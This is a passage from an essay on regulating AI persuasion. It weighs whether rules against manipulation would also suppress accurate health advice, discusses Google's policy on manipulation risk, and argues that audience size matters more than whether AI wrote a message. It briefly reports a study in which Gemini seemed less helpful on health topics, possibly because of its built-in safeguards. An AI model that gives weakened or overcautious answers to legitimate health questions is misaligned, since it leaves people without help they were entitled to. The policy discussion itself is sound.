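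Rules against persuasion could also block or weaken accurate health advice. A limit on repeated contact would apply to vaccination reminders, and a general warning about AI might make people doubt a chatbot that correctly tells them to see a doctor. Experiments by Akbulut and colleagues give weak evidence of this problem. Participants found Gemini less knowledgeable, less helpful and more repetitive on health than on finance or policy, and the researchers suspect that its built-in safeguards were partly responsible. The health experiments used fictitious supplements, so they don't show that anyone missed useful advice.

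In its policy, Google also argues against security measures that would greatly slow innovation. It expects manipulation to cause harm more slowly than some other misuses of AI, and it expects society to be able to defend itself. Journalists and opponents can answer a public campaign, but they have much less chance of answering a private conversation or a claim that spreads two days before a vote.

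The most basic objection is that ordinary advocacy also changes minds permanently. Teachers, preachers and campaigners hope to do this, and few people would want them to run a holdout group first. If someone accepts a sound argument and still agrees with it ten years later, nobody has harmed her. Akbulut and colleagues similarly distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion, which gives people relevant facts and lets them reflect.

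So a lasting effect is not a harm in itself, though it makes a false or manipulative message more harmful. It also seems wrong to base the rules only on whether AI wrote the message. A law that covered only AI-written messages would not have helped the readers of email B, which a person wrote. Audience size and the work checking takes are a better basis for deciding how much care to require. A volunteer who writes to thirty neighbours can reasonably rely on her own judgment, while a group with four million subscribers has the resources to spend half a day checking its main claim.
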